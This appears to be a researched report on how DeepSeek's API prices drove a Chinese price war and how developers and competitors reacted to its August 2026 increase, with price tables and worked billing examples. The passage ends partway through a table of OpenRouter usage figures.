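# How developers and competitors responded to DeepSeek's August 2026 API price increase

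## How had DeepSeek's low prices driven a price war?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, founded in 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. It makes large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sells software developers access to them. From May 2024 it charged far less than its rivals, and Chinese competitors cut their own prices more than once in response, which the press called a price war. On 17 August 2026, Beijing time (16:00 UTC on 16 August), DeepSeek introduced the higher prices it had announced with the finished version of its V4-Pro model (DeepSeek, 2026).

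### How developers pay for a model

Developers pay to send requests from their software to a model and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. For OpenAI's ChatGPT, 1,000 tokens equal about 750 English words (Lim, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, 2024). Providers publish a list price per million tokens, but large customers may negotiate a discount.

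DeepSeek charges three rates. The highest is for output tokens, which include everything the model writes, even its reasoning. Cache-miss input is text that the provider must process from scratch, and it is charged at the full input rate. Cache-hit input is text that the provider has recently processed and stored, and it costs much less. When DeepSeek (2024) introduced this storage in August 2024, it charged $0.014 per million tokens for cache-hit input and $0.14 for cache-miss input. The discount applies only if the repeated text starts at the first token of the request, so a repeated passage in the middle of new text is charged at the full rate. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching* guide, the system clears unused text, usually within a few hours to a few days.

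Before August 2026, DeepSeek's product page listed V4-Pro at $0.003625 per million tokens of cache-hit input, $0.435 of cache-miss input and $0.87 of output. At those prices, if a program sends the model a 100,000-token request, most of it a long financial report, and gets back a 2,000-token answer, the exchange costs about 4.5 cents, nearly all of it for input. When the user asks a 500-token follow-up question, the program resends the whole conversation, but 102,000 tokens of it now count as cache-hit input and cost less than a twentieth of a cent. With another 2,000-token answer, the second exchange costs about 0.23 cents, about a twentieth as much as the first. Coding agents, which resend their history at each step of a job, can buy most of their input at the cache-hit price.

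DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run a model. V4 carries the standard MIT licence, as Willison noted in *DeepSeek V4* (2026), so anyone can download the files, run them and sell access without paying DeepSeek. The V4-Pro files take up 865 gigabytes, which is too large for most office computers but not for a hosting company. Doubleword, one such company, lists a July 2026 version of the smaller V4-Flash at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. DeepSeek charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V4-Flash before August. A developer that publishes its weights therefore competes with companies that sell its own model and have no training costs to recover.

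### The first round, May 2024

DeepSeek released its V2 model on 6 May 2024 at 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan ($0.28) per million output tokens. It also released the weights, and The Decoder reported that anyone could run the model locally for free. Baidu, the search company, was then charging 120 yuan ($16.50) per million tokens for a version of its Wenxin 4.0 model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

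Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, moved first, cutting the price of its GLM-3-Turbo model from 5 yuan to 1 yuan ($0.14) on 11 May. On 15 May, nine days after DeepSeek introduced its low prices, TikTok's owner ByteDance priced its top Doubao model at 0.8 yuan ($0.11). Alibaba undercut ByteDance on 21 May by cutting the price of its Qwen-Long model by 97%, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan (about $0.07). Four hours later, Baidu responded by making two of its lighter models free. Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek joined the next day, as Zheng reported in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (2024).

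DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had not meant to start a price war. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that his company had set its prices by adding a small margin to its costs, and that the reaction had surprised him. He said costs had fallen while the company was exploring new model designs. His interviewers reported that a new form of the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Liang said ByteDance was the first real follower, because it cut the price of a flagship model to DeepSeek's level, while Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product. He believed the big companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were matching its prices at a loss.

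Published prices support what Liang said about Zhipu, though he had an interest in presenting his own prices as honest and his rivals' as subsidised. Even after a second cut in June took more than half off its price, Zhipu's GLM-4 cost 0.10 yuan per 1,000 tokens (TechNode, 2024). That is 100 yuan ($14) per million tokens, a hundred times what DeepSeek charged for V2's input.

It is less clear whether the big companies lost money. KrASIA described their models as a storefront for cloud services, on which they could still make a profit. A start-up with only a model to sell could not do this. Lee Kai-Fu, who runs the start-up 01.AI, refused to join the price war and kept his Yi-Large model at 20 yuan (about $2.80). Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social network Sina Weibo, told Zheng's newspaper that models had become so alike that companies had to follow any price cut or fall behind.

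Price cuts continued through 2024. In December, ByteDance cut 85% from the price of a model that interprets images, and its Doubao models were by then processing 4 trillion tokens a day, 33 times the figure for May, according to The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024).

### DeepSeek's prices in 2025

DeepSeek also raised its own prices in February 2025. It had launched its V3 model on 26 December 2024 at a promotional rate close to V2's, which lasted 45 days. TechNode (2025) reported that from 9 February the price of cache-miss input doubled to 2 yuan ($0.27) and that of output quadrupled to 8 yuan ($1.09). Demand had exceeded the company's server capacity, and the week before the increase DeepSeek had stopped letting developers add money to their accounts. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* attributed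 the increase to this demand. Because the promotion was temporary, the capacity shortage may explain only why DeepSeek did not extend it.

Later that month, DeepSeek introduced off-peak discounts to shift some of the load to the night. Between 12.30am and 8.30am Beijing time, it took 50% off V3 and 75% off R1, its reasoning model, the South China Morning Post reported. It returned to off-peak pricing in 2026.

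Rivals continued to compete on price. Baidu released Ernie 4.5 in March 2025 at about a hundredth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to TMTPost's November 2026 history of the price war, *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始* ("The price war in China's model industry is over, but the cost war has only begun").

DeepSeek raised its API prices and then cut them in September 2025. With the V3.1 model, DeepSeek (2025) announced the end of its night discount and new rates from 5 September, which raised the output price to $1.68. When the experimental V3.2-Exp followed, DeepSeek (2025) advertised API prices more than 50% lower, and The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* listed output at $0.42. The new model used sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others, so the price cut followed a drop in processing costs, as it had with V2; long inputs became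 several times cheaper to process.

### V4 and the second round, April to June 2026

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released preview versions of the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Willison recorded V4-Pro's launch price as $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25. But V4-Pro's output cost eight times as much as that of DeepSeek's earlier V3.2-Exp.

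That price lasted only a few days. DeepSeek took 75% off V4-Pro until 5 May and cut the price of cache-hit input across its API to a tenth of what it had been, according to Gülen's *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount* (2026). Together, the two cuts lowered V4-Pro's cache-hit price to 0.025 yuan ($0.0036), a fortieth of the old price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) described the discount as a direct challenge to US providers' pricing. DeepSeek later extended the discount to the end of May, then announced on 22 May that it would be permanent, according to Zhang's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*.

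DeepSeek's list prices, in US dollars per million tokens, with yuan in brackets where the source gives them:

| From | Model | Cache-hit input | Cache-miss input | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | V2 | no separate rate until August 2024 | 0.14 (1) | 0.28 (2) | KrASIA |
| 26 December 2024 | V3, promotional | 0.014 (0.1) | 0.14 (1) | 0.27 (2) | TechNode |
| 9 February 2025 | V3 | 0.068 (0.5) | 0.27 (2) | 1.09 (8) | TechNode |
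| 5 September 2025 | V3.1 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 1.68 | The Decoder |
| Late September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.42 | The Decoder |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro, at launch | about 0.145, worked back from the later cuts | 1.74 | 3.48 | Willison |
| Late April 2026, permanent from 22 May | V4-Pro | 0.003625 (0.025) | 0.435 (3) | 0.87 (6) | DeepSeek, Zhang |
| Late April 2026 | V4-Flash | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 | DeepSeek |

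Analysts whom Zhang cited attributed the permanent price cut to engineering, since V4-Pro needs only 27% of the computation of its predecessor and 10% of the memory for stored context. Both figures come from DeepSeek's technical paper, and the passage Willison quoted from it applies them to inputs of a million tokens. Most requests are much shorter, so the saving on them may be smaller. The timing also suggests that lower costs were not the only reason for the cut. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch DeepSeek had expected to lower V4-Pro's price later in the year, as Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 processors. The discount came within days instead. Zhang's article also gave a commercial motive: cheap access would draw developers into building on DeepSeek's models, and their growing use would spread the company's fixed costs.

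Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, responded most directly. Its *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) introduced permanent price cuts of up to 99% from 27 May and the same rates for inputs of any length. Xiaomi credited better caching, which let it store nearly five times as many tokens as before. The new rates matched DeepSeek's, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). The 99% cut was the largest on Xiaomi's price list, so a customer's total bill would have fallen by less unless every charge was for that item.

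Four more companies appear beside Xiaomi in AI Weekly's *Five Chinese AI Labs Cut Token Prices Up to 99%*, a summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, but what they did was more limited:

- Alibaba halved the price of Qwen3.7-Max for the "618" shopping festival in June, which makes it a seasonal promotion.
- Tencent took nearly 70% off Hy-MT2-Pro, a translation model.
- ByteDance brought out Seedance 2.0 Mini, a smaller version of its video generator, at 23 yuan ($3.40) per million tokens. That was half the standard Seedance rate, but for a lesser product.
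- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, halved the price of its new flagship, M3. It also sold M3 by subscription, at $7.24 to $69.28 a month, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices*.

Of the five companies, only Xiaomi clearly matched DeepSeek with a permanent price cut on general-purpose text models. But the cuts extended beyond these companies, as TMTPost's history counts several general chat models whose prices fell by more than 90% in June. Jiang (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek's permanent discount had forced ByteDance and Tencent to follow. Bank of America analysts said in AI Weekly that such cuts spread because the leading Chinese models differed little in ability, which left companies to compete on price. Zhang Junlin had given the same reason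 two years earlier.

### Rising prices in the same months

Meanwhile, other prices were rising. Zhipu had raised its API prices three times in 2026 by early June, according to TMTPost's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek* ("Zhipu, raising prices, v. DeepSeek, cutting them"). Alibaba and Tencent, both on AI Weekly's list, were charging more in other parts of their business. Alibaba's cloud arm had announced in March that it would raise computing and storage prices by 5% to 34%, and Tencent's cloud arm had raised the price of the top business subscription to its coding assistant by 154%. Tencent Cloud also raised its API fees twice in the year to August, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*.

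Rising computing costs put pressure on providers. High-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in large amounts, had become more than six times as expensive in half a year, Zhang reported, while agents were multiplying the number of tokens each customer used. Some providers had raised API prices by as much as 463%. Tencent and Alibaba each cut the price of a model to win developers and raised other charges to pay for servers.

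DeepSeek faced the same strain within weeks of making its discount permanent. On 29 June it emailed API customers to say it would double its V4 prices in peak hours (9am to noon and 2pm to 6pm Beijing time) to distribute resources better and keep the service stable. Jiang reported that V4-Pro's output price would rise from 6 yuan to 12 yuan ($1.77) per million tokens during those hours.

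## What did DeepSeek change in August 2026, and why?

DeepSeek announced a peak-hour surcharge in June but never charged it. In August it replaced that plan with a much larger increase, which raised prices at all hours and set off-peak rates at half the new peak rates.

### From a surcharge to a general increase

The June email tied the surcharge to the official release of V4, then due in mid-July, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek V4正式版要来了，API高峰时段价格翻倍* (2026) ("The official DeepSeek V4 is coming, and peak-hour API prices will double"). Off-peak prices would stay the same. V4-Flash's output, for example, would cost 4 yuan ($0.56) per million tokens in peak hours and 2 yuan ($0.28) at other times. Yicai pointed out on 30 June that this was not a general increase. Some developers complained to Yicai that the peak hours covered most of the Chinese working day, while customers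 in Europe and America would mostly pay the old price.

The release was then delayed. DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash on 31 July without V4-Pro, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026), and kept the existing prices. On 6 August, it posted a notice on its documentation site that it would raise API prices overall "in the near future", with a "significant increase expected". It gave no date or amount and told customers to plan their use accordingly, as Investing.com reported in *DeepSeek warns of 'significant' price hike for its API services* (2026).

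DeepSeek announced the new prices on the evening of 13 August, alongside the official V4-Pro. They took effect at the start of 17 August, giving customers just over three days to prepare. Yicai reported that people could try the new model for free on DeepSeek's website and app, and that the new prices affected only API customers.

News reports disagree about whether DeepSeek was already charging peak prices in July. Yicai wrote on 6 August that peak pricing had begun in the middle of that month, and The Standard's *Deepseeks API to see significant price hike in near future* gave the same date for the introduction of the "pricing plans". DeepSeek's own pages show that customers were still paying flat rates:

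- On 5 August its pricing page still stated that the API "will soon adopt" peak pricing, from a date to be announced. Zieminski (2026) quoted the page in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, after noticing that several websites had reported the surcharge as already in force.
- Its documentation listed the official V4-Pro, numbered 0813 after its release date, at the old flat prices, TechNode reported. The surcharge therefore had not started even when the model came out.
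- In its 13 August notice, DeepSeek wrote that it was "introducing peak and off-peak rates", which it would hardly have done if they had existed for a month.

The mistake probably arose because DeepSeek had planned to start the surcharge in mid-July, and some reporters assumed that it had.

### The new price list

The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens, with yuan in brackets. Peak hours remained 9am to noon and 2pm to 6pm, Beijing time.

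| Model | Type of token | Before 17 August | New peak price | New off-peak price | Increase at peak | Increase off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | Cache-hit input | 0.003625 (0.025) | 0.044 (0.3) | 0.022 (0.15) | 1,100% | 500% |
| V4-Pro | Cache-miss input | 0.435 (3) | 1.32 (9) | 0.66 (4.5) | 200% | 50% |
| V4-Pro | Output | 0.87 (6) | 3.96 (27) | 1.98 (13.5) | 350% | 125% |
| V4-Flash | Cache-hit input | 0.0028 (0.02) | 0.0147 (0.1) | 0.0073 (0.05) | 400% | 150% |
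| V4-Flash | Cache-miss input | 0.14 (1) | 0.44 (3) | 0.22 (1.5) | 200% | 50% |
| V4-Flash | Output | 0.28 (2) | 1.32 (9) | 0.66 (4.5) | 350% | 125% |

The new yuan prices come from China Securities Journal's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026) ("DeepSeek API prices to change from 17 August"), and the new dollar prices for output come from Rai's Bloomberg report *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). The new dollar prices for input are converted from yuan at the exchange rate implied by the output prices, about 6.82 yuan to the dollar. The percentages compare yuan prices. The dollar increases are slightly larger because DeepSeek had set its old dollar prices at a different exchange rate.

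Off-peak use cost at least one and a half times the old price for every type of token, because DeepSeek set off-peak prices at half the new peak prices, which were at least three times the old ones. V4-Pro's output now cost 13.5 yuan off-peak, more than the 12 yuan DeepSeek had planned in June to charge at peak.

A customer's savings from the off-peak rate depended partly on their location. Zieminski converted the peak hours to other time zones. In New York in summer, they run from 9pm to midnight and from 2am to 6am, so an American office could work all day at the off-peak rate. In Copenhagen, the second peak period lasts from 8am to noon. A program that ran evenly around the clock would be charged peak prices for 7 hours a day and cost about 65% of what it would at peak prices all day.

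DeepSeek also made its prices more uniform. On the August list, every V4-Pro price was three times the corresponding V4-Flash price, and cache-hit input on both models cost 1/30 as much as cache-miss input. Previously, V4-Pro's cache-hit input had cost 1/120 as much as its cache-miss input and barely more than V4-Flash's cache-hit input. V4-Pro's cache-hit input had the largest increase on the list because its price had been so low since the April discounts.

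### What happened to a V4-Pro bill

Suppose a customer uses 100 million V4-Pro tokens: 90 million of cache-hit input, 8 million of cache-miss input and 2 million of output. At the old prices, the cache hits cost $0.33, the cache misses $3.48 and the output $1.74, or $5.55 in total. At the new peak prices, they cost $3.96, $10.56 and $7.92, or $22.44 in total.

Suppose another customer, perhaps one running a coding agent, also uses 100 million tokens, but 98 million are cache-hit input, 1.5 million are cache-miss input and 0.5 million are output.

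| Use of 100 million V4-Pro tokens | Old bill | New off-peak bill | New peak bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million cache-hit, 8 million cache-miss, 2 million output | $5.55 | $11.22 (2.0 times) | $22.44 (4.0 times) |
| 98 million cache-hit, 1.5 million cache-miss, 0.5 million output | $1.44 | $4.14 (2.9 times) | $8.27 (5.7 times) |

The second customer still pays much less, but their bill grows by a larger multiple because cache hits made up more of their old bill. At peak, the price rose twelvefold for cache-hit input, threefold for cache-miss input and 4.5-fold for output. Cache hits were 6% of the first customer's old bill, so their twelvefold rise had little effect on the total. They were 25% of the second customer's old bill and make up 52% of it at the new peak prices.

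If the first customer had switched to the smaller model, V4-Flash, the same tokens would have cost $7.48 at the new peak prices, more than they had cost on V4-Pro before the increase. To pay less than the old V4-Pro bill, the customer would also have had to move the work to off-peak hours, when it would have cost $3.74.

These calculations assume that a job takes the same number of tokens before and after the change. When it released the official V4-Pro, DeepSeek let customers choose low, high or maximum reasoning effort on both models. Since DeepSeek bills reasoning as output, customers could offset some of the increase by choosing the low setting for simple jobs. But DeepSeek recommended the high setting for everyday agent work, which uses the cache most.

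### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

The one reason DeepSeek gave publicly was in its change log, which PYMNTS quoted in *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026). DeepSeek wrote that it would adopt peak and off-peak pricing "to allocate resources more reasonably" and to encourage users to schedule their tasks around it. This explains why the two rates differ, but not why both are higher than the old price. The June plan had offered the same 50% saving for avoiding busy hours and would have left off-peak prices unchanged. On the general increase, DeepSeek wrote only that it was adjusting prices with the official release of the V4 models.

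Better models are a weak explanation for the price increase. DeepSeek said the official models improved on the previews, with large gains in agent work, but it sold the official V4-Flash at the old price for more than two weeks before raising it. V4-Flash's cache-miss and output prices also rose by the same percentages as V4-Pro's.

#### Too few servers for the demand

A shortage of computing power explains more. Yicai reported on 6 August that DeepSeek had attributed several outages in 2026 to demand for computing power exceeding supply and to systems that were not resilient enough. The most recent outage, on 22 July, lasted about four hours. If servers are short for most of the day, an afternoon surcharge is not enough, and a company has to discourage use at all hours, which a general price increase does.

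Demand for V4-Flash was high before the price increase. It processed 7.22 trillion tokens in the week from 27 July to 2 August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The Standard reported that this was more than any other model there. DeepSeek announced the increase on 6 August. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase* (2026) attributed the increase to this demand and described the official V4-Flash as the fastest-growing model ever by token use.

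OpenRouter's figure is an imperfect measure of the load on DeepSeek's own servers. It excludes customers who deal with DeepSeek directly, and because anyone can host V4-Flash, other companies may have processed some of the tokens it counts. The official V4-Flash was available for only the last three days of that week, so much of the demand must have been for the preview version. The July failure happened before the official model came out, so the surge in early August may have worsened the shortage but didn't create it.

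#### The Ascend forecast

When DeepSeek launched the V4 previews in April, it expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply in the second half of the year, not rise. It said the model would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and that the price would drop once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes became available in large quantities, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. A supernode is a large group of processors linked closely enough to work as one machine. According to the same article, US export controls had helped Huawei by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, but separate controls on chipmaking equipment had limited how many Ascend chips could be made for it, so supply might fall short.

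Whether the forecast failed depends on the price used for comparison. DeepSeek made the forecast before it introduced the discount that became permanent in May. The new peak price was 24% lower for cache-miss input and 14% higher for output than at V4-Pro's launch, and the new off-peak prices were lower for both. The first customer in the example would have paid about $34 in the few days after launch, more than at the August peak. In effect, DeepSeek cut the price before the new chips could have arrived in quantity, then reversed much of the cut in August.

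DeepSeek may therefore have set its spring prices expecting chips to arrive faster than they did. This is an inference, since DeepSeek's 13 August notice didn't mention chips. TMTPost similarly suggested on 19 August that the increase might be connected with the tightening supply of computing power. Some developers apparently thought so too, as Yicai reported that users were hoping new Ascend chips would reach the market in large numbers and let DeepSeek cut its prices again.

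DeepSeek had also tried to get more out of its existing servers. Shortly before the June email, it presented DSpark, a system that it said could speed up responses by as much as 85% while relying less on the most advanced chips, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026). DSpark uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens at a time and the main model checks them together. The article treated DSpark and the surcharge as parts of the same effort, since faster software frees some capacity and higher prices ration the rest. It also noted that AI chip rental prices were rising everywhere and that Amazon had recently raised its prices.

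#### Losses, fundraising and a stock-market listing

DeepSeek may have been losing money at the old prices, but there is little evidence for this. For a July version of V4-Flash, Doubleword charged about a third less than DeepSeek's old price for both cache-miss input and output. Unless Doubleword was selling at a loss, this suggests a company could cover the cost of running V4-Flash at the old price. Doubleword did not have to pay to train the model, though, and V4-Pro is much larger and more expensive to run. DeepSeek could have made a small profit on each V4-Flash token and still earned far too little to pay for its research.

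By a rough calculation, the old prices could bring in little revenue. When DeepSeek announced its June plan, Goldman Sachs estimated that V4-Flash would earn an average of about 12 cents per million tokens of all types, Yicai reported. At that rate, the 7.22 trillion tokens that made V4-Flash the most-used model on OpenRouter would be worth about $870,000 for the week. That figure is probably too high, because the estimate included a surcharge that DeepSeek never charged.

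Investors would want more revenue than that. Rai reported that DeepSeek was raising a large round of funding and had begun preparing to list its shares, possibly before the end of the year. For the first time, Liang Wenfeng would have to balance investors' expectations against rapid growth and the cost of computing infrastructure. The Next Web's *DeepSeek built a Claude Code rival, then quadrupled its prices* put the company's latest valuation at about $71 billion. It argued that the fourfold increase was mainly about profit, since higher costs seemed a less likely explanation for a model as efficient as V4-Pro.

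That argument is incomplete because, although the model had not become less efficient since May, the memory and processors needed to run it had become more expensive. A company can also run short of servers for even a more efficient model if enough people use it. The Next Web's other evidence is more suggestive. DeepSeek released a developer preview of DeepSeek Harness on the day it published the new prices. This software lets a model read files, edit code and browse the web until it finishes a job. Anthropic sells a similar product, Claude Code. A company that builds such a product has something to sell besides cheap tokens, though DeepSeek's version also works with other companies' models.

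The increase could also raise revenue while keeping DeepSeek cheaper than some rivals. Even at its peak price, V4-Pro's output cost $3.96, compared with $15 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

DeepSeek has acknowledged the shortage of computing power, but a commercial motive is inferred from the timing. The shortage would have strengthened any such motive. A company with idle servers can earn more by cutting prices and selling more tokens, as DeepSeek had done in the spring. Once its servers are full, it can't sell more tokens until it gets more chips, so the quickest way to increase revenue is to charge more per token.

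## How did developers respond, and did they use DeepSeek less?

Developers reacted before DeepSeek said how much prices would rise. On 6 August, when the company warned only of a "significant" increase, a Chinese AI blogger who writes as Digital Life Khazix posted that DeepSeek's low prices had given developers the confidence to run agents in earnest and build products on them. The blogger wrote that an increase was reasonable given the cost of training and running models, but that it still felt like a betrayal. Hundreds of people commented within hours, and some asked what they could use instead, according to China Entrepreneur magazine's *梁文锋，告别“价格屠夫”* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng says farewell to the 'price butcher'").

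### How much more would customers pay?

Customers the magazine interviewed said they would accept about double the price. A researcher who used the API as a personal assistant, for technical reports and for analysing shares said he would leave if the price more than doubled. A developer of agent software would also accept a doubling, because DeepSeek was so much cheaper than its competitors. But he thought a ChatGPT Plus subscription would be the best value once DeepSeek raised its prices, and he already needed other models for image work. An executive at one of China's five largest cloud companies expected DeepSeek to remain the cheapest and guessed that the increase would be threefold at most.

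The prices published a week later put many customers over the researcher's limit. In the earlier example of 100 million tokens, including 90 million cache hits, the V4-Flash bill rose from $1.93 to $3.74 off-peak and $7.48 at peak. A customer with that mix could keep the bill from doubling only by staying out of peak hours.

V4-Pro's new peak prices, 9 yuan per million tokens of input and 27 yuan per million of output, were now also near the top of the usual range for Chinese flagship models. China Entrepreneur put that range at 5 to 10 yuan ($0.73 to $1.47) for input and 10 to 30 yuan ($1.47 to $4.40) for output. One developer told Yicai on 13 August that DeepSeek was no longer cheap and now cost the same as similar models, and that V4-Pro was poor value at such prices.

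### Liang's claim that doubling would barely matter

Price elasticity measures how strongly customers react to a price change. It is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. If a price doubles (a rise of 100%) and use falls by 10%, the elasticity is −0.1 and revenue rises to 1.8 times its earlier level. If use falls by half, the elasticity is −0.5 and revenue stays the same.

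According to a second-hand account in China Entrepreneur, Liang Wenfeng told investors before the increase that developers' demand barely depended on price when prices were very low, and that even doubling the price would not noticeably reduce token use. If he was right, DeepSeek could double its prices and almost double its revenue.

If so, doubling prices would also do little to relieve DeepSeek's overloaded servers, because customers would still send nearly as many requests. To free capacity, DeepSeek would have to raise prices to much more than double, or charge extra at the busiest times. It did both in August, though nobody has reported that this was its reasoning.

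The small size of the bills supports Liang. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found in late July that an average task in its tests cost about $0.03 with V4-Flash, compared with $0.86 with Kimi K3, $1.86 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 with Anthropic's Fable 5. At four times the price, the V4-Flash task would still cost about $0.12. An executive quoted by China Entrepreneur objected that K3 and Fable 5 were the wrong comparison, because V4-Flash was closer in ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but even Opus 4.8 cost about 85 times as much as V4-Flash for output.

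But people who choose a cheap model tend to care about price. Yicai reported in October that companies still paid for the world's best models when a job was valuable or risky, and used Chinese models for the many jobs where cost mattered more. A company may run one of those cheaper jobs millions of times, so an extra 9 cents per run adds up.

Liang's claim was also about how many tokens developers use, which can differ from how many they buy from DeepSeek. Because the weights are open, developers can pay another host to run V4-Flash, so DeepSeek can lose sales even if total use stays the same.

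### What customers changed

Customers who stayed had several ways to offset the increase, including raising their own prices. A woman who runs an image agent tripled what she charged her users after her costs at least tripled. If her other costs stayed the same, this protected her profit on each sale. When customers raised prices this way, DeepSeek's volume depended partly on whether their users would pay more.

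Others moved work to off-peak hours, which halved the cost, or from V4-Pro to V4-Flash, which cut it by two-thirds. Some work, such as sorting documents, can wait until the evening, but a chatbot that answers customers during the Chinese working day can't. Scheduling became easier on 23 August, when DeepSeek began charging the off-peak rate all weekend, according to Eastmoney's *中国AI大模型调用量连续十七周领跑* (2026) ("Chinese AI models lead in usage for a seventeenth straight week").

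Some developers tried to raise their cache-hit rates. Since only repeated text at the start of a request gets the discount, they could save money by putting fixed instructions and documents first and anything that changes at the end. At V4-Pro's peak prices, each million input tokens that hit the cache instead of missing it saves $1.28, compared with $0.43 before the increase. With the mix in the example above, raising the cache-hit rate from 92% to 95% of input would cut a peak V4-Pro bill from $22.44 to about $18.50.

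A few customers planned to switch to OpenAI's GPT models, but whether that would save money depended on the model and the hour. OpenAI had recently cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by 80%, as Song (2026) reported in *前五全是中国产品！中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑* ("The top five are all Chinese"). Luna cost $0.02 per million tokens for cached input, $0.20 for new input and $1.20 for output. The example's 100 million tokens would cost about $6 on Luna, less than V4-Flash at peak but more than V4-Flash off-peak. For the earlier example of a coding agent, with 98 million cache hits, the two models would cost nearly the same at peak ($2.76 for V4-Flash and about $2.90 for Luna), and V4-Flash would cost half as much off-peak. These comparisons assume that both models need the same number of tokens for a job.

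Companies that ran DeepSeek's weights on their own computers paid nothing extra. The executive who had objected to the comparison with K3 told China Entrepreneur that the increase hardly affected his company, which makes specialised models. Its developers used DeepSeek, GLM and K3 models on an internal network, so the company paid for processors and electricity but paid DeepSeek nothing. He thought the increase would mainly affect small developers, start-ups and personal projects, which can rarely afford the hardware. He also said he respected DeepSeek for announcing the increase openly when other companies raised prices quietly.

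### Reactions outside China

Developers abroad made many of the same calculations. The AI developer Michael Guo wrote on X that raising prices was risky when Meta and OpenAI had new models he considered about as good and competitively priced, TechCentral.ie reported. He wrote this before DeepSeek published the amounts.

On English-language developer forums, discussion turned to the cache-hit price after 13 August. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek's models tend to take many steps and reason at length, so a typical agent job relied on cache-hit input and output, whose prices had risen most. Another expected no more stories of people using a billion tokens for $4. But commenters noted that the new cache-hit price was still lower than any they knew of from another host, which made leaving DeepSeek less attractive for people running coding agents.

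Commenters were more critical of V4-Pro than of V4-Flash. One considered V4-Pro finished because its extra cost over V4-Flash had already been hard to justify and had now grown. Another replied that it was still cheaper than anything of similar ability. For some people the amounts were trivial. One who spent about $5 a month on DeepSeek joked about tipping the barista less to afford $15.

### A one-day fall on OpenCode

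The figures showing the largest drops came from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent whose developer also sells access to models. Between 16 and 17 August, use of V4-Flash there reportedly fell by 59.1% and use of V4-Pro by 55.7%. On their own, these figures would suggest that most customers left or cut back on the day prices rose.

The fall in use on OpenCode is weak evidence of how customers respond to prices, mainly because OpenCode lowered its own usage allowances at about the same time. Many of its users also paid nothing per token. TechNode reported that V4-Flash processed 8 trillion tokens on OpenCode on 1 August, of which 5 trillion came from free trials. If OpenCode had ended the trials that day, V4-Flash use would have fallen by 62.5% even if no paying customer had left. There is no figure for the free share on 16 August. Use of the two models also fell by similar amounts, even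 though V4-Pro's cache-hit price rose twelvefold at peak and V4-Flash's fivefold. This fits a cut in allowances for both models better than a reaction to their separate prices.

The two days are also hard to compare. The 16th was a Sunday, when work patterns differ, and the last day at the old prices, so some users may have rushed to finish large jobs. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's own servers processed 28% more tokens that weekend than the weekend before. This could reflect such a rush, or interest in the official V4-Pro, released the Thursday before.

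### What happened on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures cover a longer period and measure use in two ways. Song's weekly reports in National Business Daily, including those of 10 August, 31 August and 21 September, count all use of a model, regardless of host. Eastmoney reprinted the newspaper's report for the week of the increase, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a total for early September. *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), by the cloud-cost software company Vantage, estimates the number of tokens processed by each host, including DeepSeek itself.

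The table gives trillions of tokens per week. Figures marked "about" are calculated backward from the next week's percentage change. The column for DeepSeek's own servers is the sum of Vantage's daily figures for all DeepSeek models.

| Week | Official V4-Flash, all hosts | Preview V4-Flash, all hosts | V4.1-Flash, all hosts | All models on OpenRouter | DeepSeek's own servers | Sources besides Vantage |
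|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July–2 August | about 1.3 | 7.22 | not released | 56.8 | 2.64 | Song |
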